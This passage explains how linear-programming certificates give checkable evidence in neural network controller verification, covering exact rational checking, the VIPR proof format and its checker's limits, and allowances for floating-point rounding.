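A certificate gives stronger evidence. For a linear program, it consists of multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction. With exact bounds, the relaxation of the example includes p₁ ≥ x₁, q₀ ≤ γ₀ and γ₀ ≤ 1. Multiplying each by 0.5 and adding them to the query and the equations gives 0.3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.25. A checker can confirm this using fractions, without relying on the solver. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check a certificate grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. A full branch-and-bound proof needs one certificate for every discarded branch and a check that the branches cover all cases.

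Some solvers can record their whole search in the VIPR format. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) warns that the existing checker for this format relies in places on expected solver behaviour, so it is not fully independent. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes two alternatives to solvers that use ordinary arithmetic: exact solvers with rational inputs, and conservative solvers that round every bound outwards. It expects conservative solvers to be more practical. Even an exact proof describes networks that compute exactly, whereas the controller's processor rounds. An analyst can allow for this rounding by adding a small error term to the action.
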